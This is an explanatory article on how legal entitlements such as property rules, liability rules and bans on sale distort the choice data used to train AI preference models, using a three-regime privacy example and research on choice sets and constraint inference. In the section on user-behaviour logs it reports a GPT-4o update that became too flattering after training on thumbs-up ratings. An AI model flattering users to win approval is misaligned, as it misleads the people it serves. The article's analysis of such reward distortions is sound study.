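# Correcting choice data shaped by legal rights when training AI preference models

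## How legal rights get into choice data, and from there into a preference model

A preference model is a machine-learning model that gives an outcome a numerical score, which should be higher the more people prefer that outcome. Developers fit these models to records of human choices, such as which of two chatbot answers a person picked, which message got a heart reaction, or which lines of suggested code a programmer kept. They are also called reward models because their scores serve as the reward in training a chatbot or other AI system. The system learns to produce whatever scores well, so errors in the scores lead to errors in its behaviour.

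People make these choices under laws that determine what they already hold, what they must pay for and what they may not trade. Suppose two tenants like their flats equally. One has years left on her lease and turns down the landlord's offer of money to leave. The other has no lease and leaves when the landlord gives him notice. A model trained on records of who stayed can wrongly rate her as more attached to her flat than he was to his. Such records are entitlement-shaped data, meaning that they would have been different if the law had given the right to someone else. The developer wanted to learn the tenants' desire, meaning what they want as distinct from what the law lets them keep, take or refuse. Economics and causal statistics offer several methods that might recover this desire, but it is disputed whether any of them can. Some legal scholars, including Cass Sunstein, doubt that people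 have desires independent of the law.

### Entitlements and how the law protects them

The vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Calabresi and Melamed argue that when two people want incompatible things, the state has to decide which of them will prevail, because otherwise the stronger one does. The winner gets an entitlement, which is a legally protected claim to a good, a liberty or a veto that the other party does not hold. In their running example, Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence, so the state must entitle either Taney to make noise or Marshall to have quiet.

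The state has always taken a side before people make their choices. Calabresi and Melamed point out that even when a court leaves the victim of a car accident to bear the loss, the state has granted the driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will stop the victim's friends from collecting by force. People can reverse this position by buying or selling the entitlement, "but we must start somewhere". This is a problem for anyone who collects choice data, because every choice in it was made under some existing set of legal rights.

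After the state decides who holds an entitlement, it must also decide how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder agrees to, so the parties set its value rather than the state. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a price that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under a rule of inalienability, the state forbids the sale of the entitlement even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

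The same good can fall under all three rules at different times. A property rule protects Taney's house when Marshall wants to buy it, a liability rule when the government takes it for a road, and inalienability when Taney is too drunk to sign. Suppose a researcher has only a register showing who owned the house each year. If Taney kept the house because he refused Marshall's offer, his continued ownership is evidence that the house was worth more to him than the offer. If the government took it, the transfer isn't evidence of the price Taney would have accepted. If he kept it because he was too drunk to sign, his continued ownership isn't evidence of whether he wanted to sell.

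### From choices to scores

Most preference models turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the score of outcome x. The probability that a person picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives x about 73% of the choices, and a lead of 2.2 gives it about 90%. Training runs the formula backwards. The developer adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising the sum of −ln P over every choice in the data. Where many people faced the same pair and a share p of them picked x, the best-fitting lead is simply the logarithm of the odds:

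r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula is in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta fitted it to comparisons by trained annotators and used the scores to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the data can therefore identify how much higher one answer scores than another, but not either answer's absolute score, however much data there is. ("Identify" means that the data, together with stated assumptions, fit only one value.) A score of 3 for privacy is meaningful only relative to the score of what people gave up for it. Any effect a law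 has on that comparison therefore becomes part of the score, and a developer has no absolute level against which to notice the shift.

Even the difference has a causal meaning only under certain conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require, among other things, that no unrecorded trait of the people choosing affects both which comparison they face and how they decide it. In their example, medical experts and laypeople write their own questions. Experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon, so a model that has no information about who is asking may learn that people in general like jargon. A user's country can cause the same problem as her profession, because the law there affects both which offers reach her and how she responds to them.

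### Three routes from a right to a choice

A legal right can alter a recorded choice by changing the options, by changing who pays and how rich each side is, or by changing how the right's holder values the thing at stake. Correcting for one of these effects can leave the others in the data.

The crudest way legal rights shape choice data is by removing options. The holder of an inalienable right cannot sell it, and a liability rule removes the holder's option to refuse a transfer. The log still records an outcome in both cases, but the outcome is not evidence of what the person wanted, because she had only one option. A preference model trained as if every outcome were a free choice will represent the legal limit as a preference everyone shares.

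The payment route needs two measures of value. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get something she doesn't hold, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to part with something she holds. Hoffman and Spitzer, in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, illustrate both with a smelter whose smoke spoils a homeowner's view. Suppose the air is worth an amount S to the smelter, whether it is buying or selling. If the homeowner's WTA is above S and her WTP is below it, she won't sell clean air if she owns it or buy it if the smelter does. An observer would therefore see clean air when the law gives her the right to it and smoke when the law gives that right to the smelter, even though the homeowner is the same.

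One reason the two measures differ is that legal rights affect people's wealth, even if their tastes stay the same. As Calabresi and Melamed observed, a society that entitles Taney to make noise makes him richer and Marshall poorer than the opposite rule would. If their demand for noise and silence varies with their wealth, they will bargain their way to a different amount of noise under each rule. Economists long thought this effect was tiny, a belief Hoffman and Spitzer credit to Robert Willig, who argued in 1976 that the gap between the measures would be small under most circumstances, probably less than 5%. Michael Hanemann later showed that the gap can be enormous when nothing else can substitute for the good, because a person might pay only a finite sum to gain it while no finite sum would make up for losing it. Some personal data are probably closer to Hanemann's case than to Willig's,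 since no payment can make a leaked medical record secret again.

By the valuation route, a legal right changes how much its holder values the thing, apart from any change in her wealth. This pattern is called the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. The usual explanation, which Hoffman and Spitzer trace to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is that people judge outcomes relative to their current position and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Experimenters still disagree about how much of the effect is a change in what people want and how much is a change in how they answer. If the right changes what people want, a developer who hopes to remove the law's influence from the data may find no underlying preference that is independent of it.

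### One privacy choice under three laws

A hypothetical example shows each route separately. A firm wants access to the personal data of three groups of 1,000 users each. The groups differ only in their legal regime, the rules in force when they choose.

In regime A, users hold the right to data privacy and may sell it. The firm offers each user $2 for access to their data. Of the 1,000 users, 520 refuse and keep their privacy, and 480 accept.

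In regime B the firm holds the right to use the data. Each user starts with $2 and can trade it for privacy. Only 100 do, and 900 keep the $2.

In regime C the users hold the right and the law forbids its sale. All 1,000 keep their privacy.

| Regime | Who starts with the right | What a user can do | Users who end with privacy | Learned chance of choosing privacy over $2 | Learned lead of privacy over $2 |
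|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user, who may sell | Refuse or take $2 | 520 of 1,000 | 52% | +0.08 |
| B | The firm, which will sell | Give up $2 or keep it | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | −2.20 |
| C | The user, who may not sell | Nothing | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100%, if the log counts as choices | No finite value |

In both regime A and regime B, a user ends up with either privacy or $2, but not both. Someone who cared only about the outcome would decide the same way under both laws. Regime B users start with $2 to make up for the right they lack, which removes the wealth effect. The whole gap of 42 percentage points must therefore come from the difference between selling and buying, either through the valuation route or through some quirk in how people respond to the two requests. A real country that gave firms the right would be unlikely to give every user $2 as well, so in real data the wealth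 effect would add to the gap.

The example follows an earlier laboratory experiment by Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden, which Hoffman and Spitzer describe. Knetsch and Sinden gave every subject a lottery ticket, then charged half of them (the buyers) $2 to keep it and offered the other half (the sellers) $2 to give it back. Buyers ended up $2 poorer than sellers who made the same choice about the ticket. The starting money in regime B removes this difference.

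A model trained only on regime A estimates a 52% probability that people choose privacy over $2, so it scores the two almost equally. A model trained only on regime B estimates 10% and scores the money far higher. If a developer uses each model to train an assistant that handles data requests for its users, the assistant trained with the first model gets almost the same reward for keeping the data private as for giving it away, while the one trained with the second gets a clearly higher reward for giving it away. Both models reproduce their own training data exactly, so neither estimate is a statistical mistake, and more data from the same regime would only make each estimate more certain.

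The formula fails in regime C, where p is 100% and the odds are infinite, so training keeps raising privacy's lead until some technical constraint stops it. Regime C is better read as containing no comparison, because nobody could have sold. But a log that records only "kept privacy" doesn't distinguish a user who refused an offer from one who had no offer to refuse.

Pooling the data does not help. Across regimes A and B, users chose privacy 620 times out of 2,000, or 31%, which describes neither group. The pooled share also depends on how many users come from each regime. If nine users in ten came from regime A, it would be about 48%. If a firm with those users then expanded into regime B countries, the share would fall even if no user changed her mind.

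If the three groups really are alike, the same 1,000 people would split 520 to 480 between privacy and $2 under regime A, and 100 to 900 under regime B. At least 420 of them would therefore refuse both to sell their privacy for $2 and to buy it for $2. Like Hoffman and Spitzer's homeowner, they stay where the law has put them. The proof by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assumes that each person has one answer to each comparison, but these 420 people's answer to "privacy or $2?" depends on who owned the privacy to begin with.

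### Which training data are exposed

Developers train preference models on paid comparisons, logs of what users do, or a mixture. Legal rights affect the comparisons less than the logs. Nie and colleagues describe annotators at Meta who read a conversation and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. An annotator doesn't own the replies, gives up nothing by rejecting one, and could have picked any of them, so legal rights have very little influence through the options and payment routes. They can still influence her ranking through the subject of the replies. If she ranks two pieces of advice on selling one's location data, she relies on expectations formed under the law at home, and a reply telling users to "just refuse" will look sensible to her only if people where she lives can refuse.

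Legal rights can shape logs of users' behaviour because users act with their own money and data, within whatever rights they have. Several developers have described training on such logs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of messages do. In a live test, the version of the chatbot trained most heavily on this signal drew 28% more of these reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down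 ratings as a reward signal. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release because the model had become too flattering, and it thought the ratings had probably contributed.

Legal rights have little direct effect on hearts and thumbs-ups, since a user who likes a reply is not trading a right. None of these accounts measures an effect of entitlements, but Han and colleagues found a problem closely related to the options route. Their model tended to give low scores to refusals, including proper ones, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. The scores therefore recorded annoyance at a limit as a low opinion of the reply. Filtering the data helped only marginally, and the team relied on a separate safety model to counteract the tendency.

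Choice data is more exposed to the influence of legal rights when the logged action is closer to the exercise of a right. One measure Jackson and colleagues report is whether the model's edit stays in the codebase, which rose by 2.28% in their test. An edit may disappear because it was bad, or because the programmer's employer owns the code and its lawyers will not allow material under a certain licence. The log shows a deletion in both cases. An assistant that learned from consent forms, cancelled subscriptions or accepted settlements would be even more exposed, because those actions themselves transfer or retain a right.

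No developer appears to have published a correction of a deployed preference model for legal entitlements, though the general worry is familiar. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, warns that people's surroundings may constrain them to act against their values, and that developers may lack the information about individuals needed to detect this. Developers do routinely correct for other distortions. For instance, Nie and colleagues filter out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that their model does not learn to reward padding.

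*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest published method, ImplicitRM, which is built for logs of clicks and copies. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but a user who does not copy it may have disliked it or may just not tend to copy answers. The paper writes the observed signal as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if she is inclined to act on an answer she likes. When a user does not act, the method estimates how likely it is that she liked the answer anyway. Wang and colleagues tested it on three public preference datasets in which they had simulated the missing feedback themselves, so they knew the true preferences.

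The formula has no term for a legal right. If ending up with privacy counts as a positive signal in the privacy example, the method takes that signal at face value and treats all 1,000 users in regime C as certain to want privacy. In regime B, it could treat some of the 900 users who kept their $2 as people who wanted privacy but did not act. But a developer can estimate only one number from a single repeated choice, the share of users who want privacy multiplied by the share of those who act, which here is 10%. That figure fits a population in which 10% want privacy and all of them act, as well as one in which 52% want it and about 19% of those act. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who is merely passive are correct. For regime B, a developer would have to get those estimates from somewhere other than the log.

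## Modelling legal rights as limits on what people could choose

Economists describe what people want separately from the limits on what they can choose. A woman on a low income may rent a small flat, but an economist who knows her income and the local rents will not conclude that she likes small flats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an economist's model as a specification of preferences, beliefs and constraints, together with an assumption about how people's decisions fit together. One proposal for preference models is to treat legal rights as constraints. The developer records what the law allowed each person to do, and infers their preferences only from the choices they made among those options.

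Law suits this treatment better than most limits do. A statute is public and has a date on which it came into force, whereas a shopper may fail to notice a cheaper brand without anyone else being able to see that she missed it. A developer can look up whether users in a given country could sell their data in a given year, and use that one fact to correct every record from that country and year. If the law changes, the developer can reuse the model by adding or removing an option and recalculating the probabilities. The developer can also record what a law allowed without deciding whether the law was good.

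### The choice formula and the one-option case

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula that makes this possible. Write S for the choice set, meaning the options a person could in fact have taken, and r(c) for the score of option c. The probability that she picks c is

P(c from S) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in S. The number β measures how reliably people pick the option with the higher score. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for "good enough", in the sense that her choices come within a fixed margin of the best score on average. Among all the ways such a person might choose, the formula is the one that assumes least about her. Researchers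 still use it in this form, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

Because the choice set appears in the denominator, a law can change the probabilities without changing any score. Suppose a user can refuse to sell her data (score 0), sell to a licensed research body (0.5) or sell to anyone (1). With β = 1, she refuses about 19% of the time. If the law then bans sales to unlicensed buyers, she refuses about 38% of the time. The ban accounts for the whole increase, but a model whose choice set still included the banned option would fit it as a stronger preference for privacy. The formula assumes that people who lose their first choice divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares. In practice, users who wanted to sell to anyone might mostly sell to the research body instead.

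In regime C of the privacy example, where users hold the right to their data and the law forbids them to sell it, the choice set contains only privacy. The numerator and denominator of the choice probability are therefore equal, and the probability of "choosing" privacy is 1 whatever its score. Every score fits the 1,000 records equally well, so they carry no information about desire. A naive model still counts them. Across the three regimes, 1,620 of 3,000 users (54%) ended up with privacy, so the model scores privacy 0.16 above $2. Without regime C, the count is 620 of 2,000 (31%), and the ranking reverses, with privacy 0.80 below $2.

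The model can also include prices and wealth if the developer describes each outcome fully. For instance, without the starting money in regime B, a buyer would end up with "privacy and $2 less", which can be scored separately from "privacy". In its strongest form, the constraint approach therefore accounts for the options and the payments, two of the three routes by which a right affects a choice.

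The developer needs to know which options people had. Jeon and colleagues distinguish explicit choice sets, such as two robot movements shown to a person who picks one, from implicit ones, such as the countless movements a person could have demonstrated instead of the one she did. They warn that a robot may get an implicit set wrong and so learn a worse reward. A paid annotator chooses from options shown on her screen, whereas the options behind a log entry such as "kept privacy" are implicit and partly set out in statutes.

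### When the developer lists the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the assumed list of options is wrong. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheap packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

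They sorted such errors by whether the person could take the best option from the two lists combined, hers and the robot's, and by whether the robot's list omits options she has, includes options she lacks, or does both. One of the six combinations is impossible, because if the best option is only on the robot's list, that list includes at least one option she lacks, so omissions can't be its only fault. They also excluded cases in which the person picks an option missing from the robot's list, since the robot would then detect that its list was wrong.

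To compare the remaining five classes, they built four simulated worlds, each a 20 by 20 grid. The robot starts in the corner opposite the goal, and some squares contain lava. The true reward is the sum of the values for reaching the goal, touching lava and taking each step. The robot is given the first value and has to infer the other two. For each class and grid, the researchers drew six random pairs of lists, one for the human and one for the robot. A simulated human demonstrated the best path on her list. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with her list and once with its own, and planned a route from each result. Regret is how much worse the second route was than the first under the true reward. It can be negative because a wrong list sometimes leads the robot closer to the truth by luck.

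| Could the human take the best option? | The robot's list | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few options | 0.04 | Too confident |
| Yes | Too many options | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| Yes | Some missing, some wrongly added | −0.001 | Too confident |
| No | Too many options | 0.228 | Not confident enough |
| No | Some missing, some wrongly added | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

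The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list usually did not affect the robot's route. The high mean in the last row comes from a few of the 24 trials, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In those trials, the human picked the option that was worst on the robot's list. She had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out her other path and included shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava when she was trying to avoid it.

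A developer can easily make the same error about users in another country. Suppose a user's only choice is between a service that shares her data with 50 companies and one that shares it with 200. She dislikes sharing, so she takes the first. A developer used to stricter laws assumes she chose among services that share with nobody, with 10 companies or with 50. Her choice has the most sharing on that list, so the model learns that she likes sharing.

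Freedman and colleagues also proved that wrong lists do no harm on average under two conditions. The errors must be symmetric, meaning that the human having list X while the robot assumes list Y is exactly as likely as the reverse, and the human must pick the same option from either list. Swapping the two lists then turns any loss into an equal gain, so expected regret is zero. This is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. Legal limits are unlikely to meet either condition. A developer who overlooks a prohibition always errs in the same direction, by assuming an option that people did not have, and the prohibitions that distort the data are those that made people choose something other than what they would have chosen without them.

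Regime C is worse than its place in this scheme suggests. A developer who overlooks the ban assumes the user had more options than she did, an error that produced a mean regret of at most 0.228 in the experiment. Freedman and colleagues say this error can't make the robot infer the opposite of the human's preferences, because the robot's list includes all her real options and so must include something worse than what she picked. But their argument holds only if she had more than one option. A regime C user who would gladly have sold her data had only one, and it was the worse of the two the developer assumes. If the users in regimes A and C are alike, about 480 of the 1,000 records in regime C would lead the developer to infer the opposite of what the user preferred.

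### Whether to assume too many options or too few

A developer will sometimes be unsure whether the law left an option open, and researchers disagree about which way to err. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the disastrous class less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for a small one. In their example, a person with limited dexterity uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, and her best attempt spills some of it. If the robot assumes she could have made any movement, it infers that she wanted to spill coffee. If it instead compares her attempt only with similar or simpler movements, most of which spill more, it infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

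They prove that, in the worst case, a robot becomes certain of the wrong reward if it assumes too many options and learns nothing if it assumes too few. The second result generalises the regime C calculation. With one option on the list, the robot keeps its initial beliefs because every reward explains the choice equally well. They also considered waiting for people to reveal their options by using them. Even if someone has only two movements available, one much better than the other, she has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations when β is 5. An option's absence from a log is therefore weak evidence that the law had closed it. Their algorithm instead builds the list from the person's demonstrations and altered versions of them. They report that it recovered people's aims better than existing methods in simulations and a user study.

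The two papers also conflict on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot with too short a list is underconfident, while Freedman and colleagues measured overconfidence in the same situation. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that knows this, whereas the robots in the grid experiment used the noisy formula. Real choices are noisy, so a developer can't rely on the proof to predict confidence.

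In the table, listing too many options helped slightly when the best option was open to the person and did harm when it was closed. Legal prohibitions most need correcting when they close off what many people want, which favours a short list. But the worst result arose partly because the list left out a bad option that the human had and rejected. A developer who removes the attractive options the law closed should therefore be equally careful to include the unattractive ones it left open.

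Caution also has a drawback that does not appear when a robot learns from one person. Suppose the developer is unsure whether regime B users could really buy privacy and, to be cautious, treats them as having had no choice. Only regime A's records then count, and the estimate rises from 31% to 52%. Treating regime A users this way instead would lower the estimate from 31% to 10%. Discarding uncertain records from pooled data makes the estimate depend entirely on the remaining records, rather than returning the developer to a state of ignorance.

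### Inferring limits that nobody has listed

Some limits are hard to look up, such as the terms of an employment contract or the way a local court reads a statute. Constraint inference, a branch of machine learning, tries to recover such limits from behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses driving as an example. A general model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h. If drivers on a certain road never exceed 100 km/h, although going faster would get them home sooner, the road probably has a speed limit.

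Their method starts from a reward the researcher already knows, such as "reach the goal by a short path". The choice formula predicts how often people would take each path if nothing were off limits. Ruling out a path that nobody took raises the predicted probability of every path that people did take, because the total probability is divided among fewer paths. The algorithm adds the single prohibition that rules out the largest share of expected but unobserved behaviour, and repeats this until another prohibition would improve the fit very little.

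The stopping rule matters because, without one, the best-fitting set of prohibitions bans everything that nobody happened to do. In tests on a simulated grid, the algorithm inferred more false prohibitions when the stopping rule was looser and fewer when it had more demonstrations. It also missed a real prohibition on a move that people had no reason to make. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it correctly placed a barrier in the middle of the floor but added three that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry could supply the reward in that test because they had first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The legal equivalent would be choices made before the law came into force.

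The method works for regime C only if the developer already knows how much people value privacy. If the lead of privacy over $2 is known to be +0.08, as in regime A, the chance that 1,000 users who were free to sell would all keep their privacy is 0.52 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 10^284. A ban is then overwhelmingly likely. But if the lead is unknown, it could be 10, for example. Each free user would then keep her privacy with a probability of about 99.995%, and all 1,000 would do so with a probability of about 96%, compared with 100% under a ban. A log in which everyone keeps her privacy is therefore almost equally good evidence of a ban and of a strong dislike of selling.

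*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint inference algorithms usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour that the reward doesn't. A developer training a preference model cannot assume that the reward is known, because she is trying to learn it.

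Later methods handle a wider range of problems but still rely on this assumption. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the search through individual prohibitions with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed. The method can therefore handle continuous movements and doesn't need a model of how the world responds to each action. In the paper's example, there are two bridges, and the shorter one has a lion on it. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion takes the shorter bridge. After watching an expert take the longer way round, it learns to avoid the shorter bridge, without learning about the lion. But this inference depends on knowing that the expert wanted a short journey. If she might simply have enjoyed the longer walk, her choice isn't evidence that the shorter bridge should be avoided.

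People also break laws. Scobee and Sastry's method requires that no demonstration violate the constraint, so one illegal sale in regime C would stop the algorithm from inferring a total ban. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) allows for violations by treating a constraint as a penalty subtracted from the reward. In its grid experiments, the agent loses 4 points for an ordinary step and 50 for breaking a constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. This describes many laws well, since a person can usually do what the law forbids and risk a fine. But a fine that lowers her reward by 50 points leads to the same behaviour as a distaste that lowers it by 50. Glazier and colleagues can tell the two apart only because they supply the original reward.

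More recent work stays close to robotics. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for constraints that several tasks have in common. This would help identify legal limits if people's aims differed from task to task while the law stayed the same, but it could also mistake a settled dislike for a legal limit, because both would persist across tasks. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that an algorithm may learn a constraint that is wider than the actual limit. A backward reachable tube is the set of situations from which a system can no longer avoid failure, including those in which it has not yet failed. People may similarly avoid a lawful step that would leave them unable to obey the law later. For example, a firm might decline to collect data that it may lawfully collect but could not delete by the legal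 deadline. A prohibition inferred from such choices would cover conduct that the law permits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests its method on a quadcopter and a swimmer that must avoid collisions.

### What economists assume about unseen options

Econometricians have faced the same problem since Charles Manski put unobserved choice sets into a general model of choice in 1977. They usually call the options a person actually weighs up her consideration set, which may be smaller than the set of options she could take. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) explains that later work has typically separated preferences from consideration by restricting one of them, or by restricting the kind of variation in the data. Without such a restriction, different pairs of preferences and consideration sets can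 produce identical choices. The paper examines whether an economist can work out how much people gain or lose from a change without separating the two at all. A way to do this would help someone who wants to know the effect of a price rise, but a preference model requires the preferences themselves.

One restriction is to specify how consideration sets arise and estimate the chance of each possible set. As *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) points out, the number of sets doubles with every added option, so 20 options give more than a million. Asking people what they considered is easier, but their answers may reflect what they like. The paper instead uses a person's past choices as her list of options. A developer could do the same, since a user who sold her data last year was able to sell it. However, the list becomes wrong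 when the law changes, and it cannot show that someone who never sold her data was free to do so.

Other economists use partial identification, which assumes much less and gives a range instead of a single number. In the privacy example, suppose the developer does not know whether regime C users could sell. The overall share who would have chosen privacy over $2 in a free choice is then between 21% (620 of 3,000), if no regime C users would have, and 54%, if all of them would have. The width of the range shows how much the missing legal fact matters.

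It is sometimes possible to learn from prices who had no real choice. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes a model with two options in which some people consider only the first, some only the second, and the rest both. Suppose a share k of users consider only keeping their data, a share s consider only selling, and a share q of people in general prefer keeping. Then

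share who keep = k + (1 − k − s) × q

A high enough offer brings q close to zero, so anyone who still keeps her data must belong to k. An offer low enough to push q close to one reveals s in the same way. This is difficult for legal rights because the price may not move q that far. Some people would not sell a medical record for any sum, and their choices would look exactly like those of people who never considered selling.

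### From law to choice

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For a legal right and a recorded choice, the graph has three paths:

law → options → choice

law → prices and wealth → choice

law → valuation → choice

A developer who enters the correct options and payments into the choice formula accounts for the first two paths, but the effect of the third remains in the score. If holding a right makes people value it more, the formula attributes the extra value to the option itself, and the model learns it as if it were independent of the law.

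The graph is also incomplete, because laws have causes. People who care strongly about privacy may vote for strict privacy laws or move to countries that have them. Local attitudes then affect both the law and the valuation, which adds another path between law and choice that would exist even if the law had no effect on anybody. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) deals with the general problem, in which people's options depend on their tastes. A difference between two countries' choices may therefore be partly a cause of the difference in their laws.

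Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which a preference model's predictions have a causal meaning, and legal rights make each harder to meet. The first, consistency, requires the recorded choice to be the one the person would make if she faced the comparison as recorded. "Privacy or $2?" fails this condition for users who would neither sell their privacy nor buy it. A developer can fix this by recording who held the right. The second condition is that there be no unmeasured confounding, which the medical experts and their jargon violated. Local attitudes to privacy also violate it wherever they shape the law.

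The third condition, positivity, requires that every comparison actually occur in the data for each kind of person. In symbols,

0 < P(comparison | kind of person) < 1

Suppose all the data come from regime A. Every user holds the right to her data, so the probability that a user faces the buyer's question is zero. The log then contains no evidence about how many of these people would buy privacy if the firm held the right. The share could be 52% or 10%, and a larger sample from the same country would not help the developer tell which. The developer can fill the gap only by assuming that people answer both the buyer's and the seller's questions the same way, which the privacy example shows is unsafe.

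Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when positivity fails. They used a public set of comparisons in which half the conversations were ordinary requests for help and half were attempts to draw out harmful answers. People had originally judged the first half for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. An augmented version adds artificial labels for each half under the other standard. The researchers varied how often the standard matched the type of conversation during training, then tested the models on mismatched cases. When the standard had always matched the conversation type in training, all three model designs were just under 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. One design, built to keep the content of a conversation separate from the standard for judging it, clearly outperformed the others, but only when the training data contained some mismatched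 cases.

Although the experiment did not involve laws, data from one jurisdiction have the same structure, because the country fixes the legal position as the conversation fixed the standard. A second experiment suggests that the developer might not notice the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on answers whose truthfulness and obedience to instructions were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples with the correlation reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Similarly, a preference model trained and tested in one country could pass every test there but fail under another country's law.

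The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several environments, which is the reason to compare choices across legal regimes.

### Why a choice set cannot explain the gap between regimes A and B

Regimes A and B offer the same two outcomes, so even a developer with a perfect record of the law cannot explain the difference between them as a difference in options. With one set of scores, the choice formula therefore gives the same probability under both laws. If the regimes have equal numbers of users, the best fit is 31% for each, which is 21 percentage points too low for regime A and 21 too high for regime B.

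The lead of privacy over $2 is +0.08 in regime A and −2.20 in regime B. A different β for each regime would let people in one choose more carelessly than people in the other, but it could not explain this difference, because β can change the size of the lead but not its sign.

Consideration sets could still explain the data in terms of options, if we suppose that some users never thought of trading. But two incompatible versions of this explanation reproduce the counts exactly. In one, 52% of people prefer privacy to $2, and about 81% of regime B users never considered buying it. In the other, only 10% prefer privacy, and about 47% of regime A users never considered selling it. The limit isn't a legal one in either version, because the law let all these users trade.

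The last option is to add a term for the right itself to the score. Let d be how much higher privacy scores than $2 when nobody holds the right, a the amount that holding the right adds in regime A, and b the amount that lacking it subtracts in regime B. Then d + a = 0.08 and d − b = −2.20, but two equations can't determine three unknowns. If a and b are equal, d is −1.06, and 26% of people prefer privacy. That share is 10% if the whole gap comes from sellers' reluctance to part with privacy (b = 0), and 52% if it all comes from buyers' reluctance to pay for it (a = 0).

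## Comparing and reweighting choices made under different laws

Regimes A and B left a developer with two equations and three unknowns, but their logs together contain information that neither has alone. If the same kind of people choose under two laws, any difference between their choices comes from the law. Anything they would choose under both is harder to attribute to either law. A user who would refuse $2 for her privacy when she owns it, and would also pay $2 for it when the firm owns it, seems to want privacy under either law. Comparing legal regimes is useful because the part of people's choices that stays constant as the law varies may be their desire.

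A developer can try to extract this constant part by weighting the records from each legal regime, or by estimating how many people would make the same choice under both.

### Weighting people and weighting regimes

Importance weighting adjusts a sample to represent a different population by counting some records more than once and others less than once. Suppose younger and older users each make up half of the population, and under regime A 44% of the younger users and 60% of the older ones keep their privacy. The true average is 52%. But the developer's log contains 800 younger users and 200 older ones. In total, 472 of these 1,000 users keep their privacy, so her estimate is 47.2%.

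To correct this, she first decides which population she wants to describe. She then divides each group's share of that population by its share of the log:

w = share of the population / share of the log

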